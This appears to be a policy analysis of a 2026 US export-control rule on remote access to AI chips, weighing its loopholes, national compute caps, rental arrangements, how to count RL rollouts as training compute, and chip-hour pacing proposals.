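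Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are for a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to "a significant volume of computing power". The same applies if the data centre will give that access to companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. BIS decides case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

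"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP added up over all the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,824 for each chip, this equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^23 in 30 days. This would be enough to:

- reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 39 days;
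- repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about four months;
- perform 10^26 operations in ten and a half years.

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. The same chips can do up to twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, while their TPP stays the same. If the 758 chips served users instead, they could handle about 18,000 conversations at once with the 70-billion-weight model from earlier examples.

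The H20 appears not to count toward the rule's threshold. The rule covers chips in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, excluding memory sold separately. According to the National Law Review, the main test is a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below both that level and the 2023 density limits. Nvidia has needed a licence to sell the H20 to China since April 2025, but under a separate requirement that didn't change the chip's class. If H20s did count, about 5,070 of them would reach the threshold.

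A foreign company could apparently fill a data centre with H20s and rent them all to Chinese customers without a licence under this rule. With 100,000 H20s, it could serve 2.9 million conversations at once. The same chips could also repeat V3's training run in less than a week, so this gap allows a lot of training as well as inference. The gap may not matter much in practice, because few buyers outside China wanted the H20.

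BIS wrote the threshold to apply to "linked data centres" together, so that a customer can't avoid it by splitting a big cluster into small ones. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This seems to cover a pretraining run spread over several buildings of one cloud company. RL is harder to cover. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of six unrelated companies, update the weights at one site and generate rollouts at the other five, a 1:5 ratio like that in Alibaba's production job. It would be using 4,500 chips, about six times the threshold. BIS might call the six sites linked because new weights pass between them. But whether each supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows, and none of the six would necessarily know about the others.

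### An exception for recommending videos

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons these "do not pose the same national security threat". So the same chips in the same building need a licence if a Chinese company uses them for a chatbot, but not if it uses them to choose videos.

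This exemption depends on use, but it has the same terms for training a recommender as for running one. BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from "training or running" advanced models. It could still write a similar exemption for inference, covering data centres that only serve finished models.

It would then have the same enforcement problem. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for recommendations and quietly moves 2,000 of them to pretraining. Those chips could repeat V3's training run in about seven weeks. A recommender needs constant retraining on what users have just clicked, so an inspector's software would detect training in that data centre every day and have to determine which model it was for. Under an exception for inference, any sustained training would at least be suspicious.

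Suppliers have reacted to more than the rule's exact terms. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans on hold. The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which probably explains part of this reaction. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if they file monthly reports.

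Nanos and colleagues also point to a large gap in the rule, which still lets Chinese companies build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that never leave America. American authorities could inspect those chips more easily than any others, but nobody has to check what runs on them.

### A cap on all chips together

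A cap on China's total stock of AI chips would make Chinese companies choose between training and inference, without anyone having to check which they chose. The 50% ceiling in the H200 licences doesn't do this, because it doesn't count other chips, including Huawei's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to a national cap with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the new rule formally rescinds. The framework based licensing for many countries on national allocations of TPP, as ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* describes. Most were to get about 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. China was not among them, and BIS never enforced the system, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

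A cap high enough for inference would also leave room for a lot of training. Suppose China needs enough chips for 5 million people to talk to a 70-billion-weight model at once. That takes about 210,000 H100s. If their owners connected them all and used them for training at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in two weeks. Users would have to wait, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could make them wait, or train at night over a few months. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave little capacity for the public.

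The cap works better if it counts TPP instead of chips. An H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as an H100, so a company that mainly wants to serve users would get far more from its allowance by buying H20s. It would choose them on its own, so the exporter wouldn't have to refuse to sell it other chips. If the 210,000 H100s above were the whole allowance, China could instead have 1.4 million H20s with the same combined arithmetic speed, which could generate text for about eight times as many people.

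Somebody would have to count the chips already in China, and estimates vary widely. Nanos and colleagues say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, this would be 750,000 to 1 million chips, several times CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in during 2024.

Their public evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish that total. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two count differently, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. The figures also include ordinary servers, which American rules don't restrict. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too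 much for most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. An error of several hundred thousand chips would make any cap of the size discussed here nearly meaningless.

### Renting inference and keeping the switch

CNAS argues for renting because the supplier can cut the customer off. How much a rental limits training depends on what the customer gets.

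| What a Chinese company rents | Pretraining on the rented chips | Rollouts for its own model | Text for training other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run its own programs | yes | yes | yes |
| A service that runs a model it supplies | no | only if it can replace the weights often | yes |
| Answers from the supplier's model | no | no | yes, though the contract may forbid it |

The middle arrangement is the most interesting for this bargain. A cloud company could load DeepSeek's latest model, serve it to Chinese customers, and accept a new version only once a month. Ordinary users would lose little, but an RL job with 300 steps would need 300 new versions, which would take 25 years at that rate. The cloud company would also have to refuse adapters, because the developer could use them to change the model. Since the company owns the machines, it could enforce these limits without special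 chips or foreign inspectors. BIS reviews licences for rented computing case by case, so it could in principle make these terms a condition of a licence.

Cutting off the service would not undo what the customer had already gained from it. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and a company that has stored them can train on them long after the contract ends. The threat of a cut-off also makes the offer unattractive. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even though those chips would have stayed in China, and they have more reason to worry about hospitals and factories depending on a service that an American company could cut off at any time.

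### Counting rollouts as training

The draft treaty counts RL as training, but a rollout doesn't change any weights. A developer would say that only the weight updates count, while an inspector would say that the rollouts count too, because the updates are useless without them. Counting the rollouts would add a lot to the training compute total.

Suppose a model with 50 billion weights is already over the treaty's main limit, and its owner may use up to 10^23 further operations to train it. The owner fine-tunes it on 50 billion tokens that another model generated, then runs RL, using a quarter of the rollouts for updates and discarding the rest. A judge model of the same size scores every rollout.

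| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 50 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Update the weights from 250 billion tokens of rollouts | 7.5 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| Generate 1 trillion tokens of rollouts | 10 × 10^22 | 19 × 10^22 |
| Recompute probabilities for the rollouts it uses | 2.5 × 10^22 | 21.5 × 10^22 |
| Score the rollouts with the judge | 10 × 10^22 | 31.5 × 10^22 |
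| Write 200 billion tokens with a 100-billion-weight model, of which the owner keeps 50 billion | 4 × 10^22 | 35.5 × 10^22 |

If only the first two rows count, the owner has used 9 × 10^22 operations and is within the limit. If everything counts, the total is three and a half times the limit.

The two rows that change weights make up a smaller share of chip time than of operations. If the model generates text at 5% utilisation and everything else runs at 40%, the whole job takes about 937,000 H100-hours, and those two rows account for 63,000 of them. An agreement that covered the whole job and measured it in chip-hours would therefore be much stricter on RL than one that measured operations. It would also be stricter on developers with inefficient software, which would give them a reason to improve it.

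In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose measuring computing use in chip-hours. Their plan is for AI companies and has no special provisions for China. Each company would publish how it divides its computing, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would have to keep work that improves its models' capabilities below a set share. In their example, a company uses 19% of its computing to serve customers and 64% for capabilities research. Some of the computing used to serve customers produces answers that the company later trains on, and including it appears to raise the capabilities total to 66%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

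In principle, this deals with synthetic data that comes from ordinary service, though training on stored answers would raise the total for an earlier year. Text that passes between companies is harder to deal with. If twenty developers train on the same million answers, an agreement has to specify whether the computing used to generate them counts in full against each developer, is divided among them, or counts against the company that generated the answers. In distillation, a rule that counted only the computing used to generate the answers would leave out nearly all the computing behind them, which went into training the teacher model.

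In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest that it is better to classify harmless work as capabilities work than to miss something that speeds up AI. They also think nobody needs to argue over activities that use very little computing. This advice is sensible for rollouts, which use a lot of computing, but the exemption for small jobs would also excuse distillation, one of the ways to improve a weak model that uses the least computing.

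All of this depends on honest records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, describes a database listing every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data. It argues that the basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6% of all computing, a country with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 operations in seven weeks.

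Some developers may start to keep such accounts anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic allocates its computing and says the company will give outside evaluators access to check. Checking an American company that has invited auditors in is much easier than checking a Chinese data centre whose owner does not want them.

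### Thresholds and better methods

In January 2025, the American government set the threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26 training operations, where the diffusion rule's controls on model weights began, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

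*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes RL. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough. A reply points out that Kaplan wrote about most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest may have taken more compute. Even so, 30,000 H200s can perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months, and BIS had licensed almost thirty times as many chips for China by May.

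Better training methods would undermine the limit in the November rule by reducing the computing needed for a given model. A data centre just under the threshold can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, a little less than a tenth of 10^26. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years the data centre could match one of today's 10^26 runs with a year of computing. Experiments by Patel and Han suggest a slower fall, by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which would extend the wait to nearly four years. They used very small models, so the faster estimate may be nearer the truth for large ones.

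Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, the 758 H100s would become 84 after two years, about eleven servers, and many universities and ordinary businesses would need licences. The draft treaty's limit on undeclared clusters would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two, so inspectors would soon have to register single servers.

Limits on a country's total computing should stay effective longer than limits on a single training run, because researchers need computing to find better methods. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a total cap doesn't stop methods from spreading once they are found, so a developer short of chips can still learn from what others publish.

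Pachocki has proposed limiting the model instead of the computing. Developers would agree not to go below a set level of pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken this limit, because a model that predicts text well has a low loss no matter how little compute its developer used to train it. But a company could still do as much RL as it liked on any model within the limit, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks that a full system would have to make up for.

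An agreement with China would face a further difficulty, because an inspector would have to run the raw pretrained model on text its developer had never seen. The inspector would also need some way to know that the developer had handed over its best model and not an older one.
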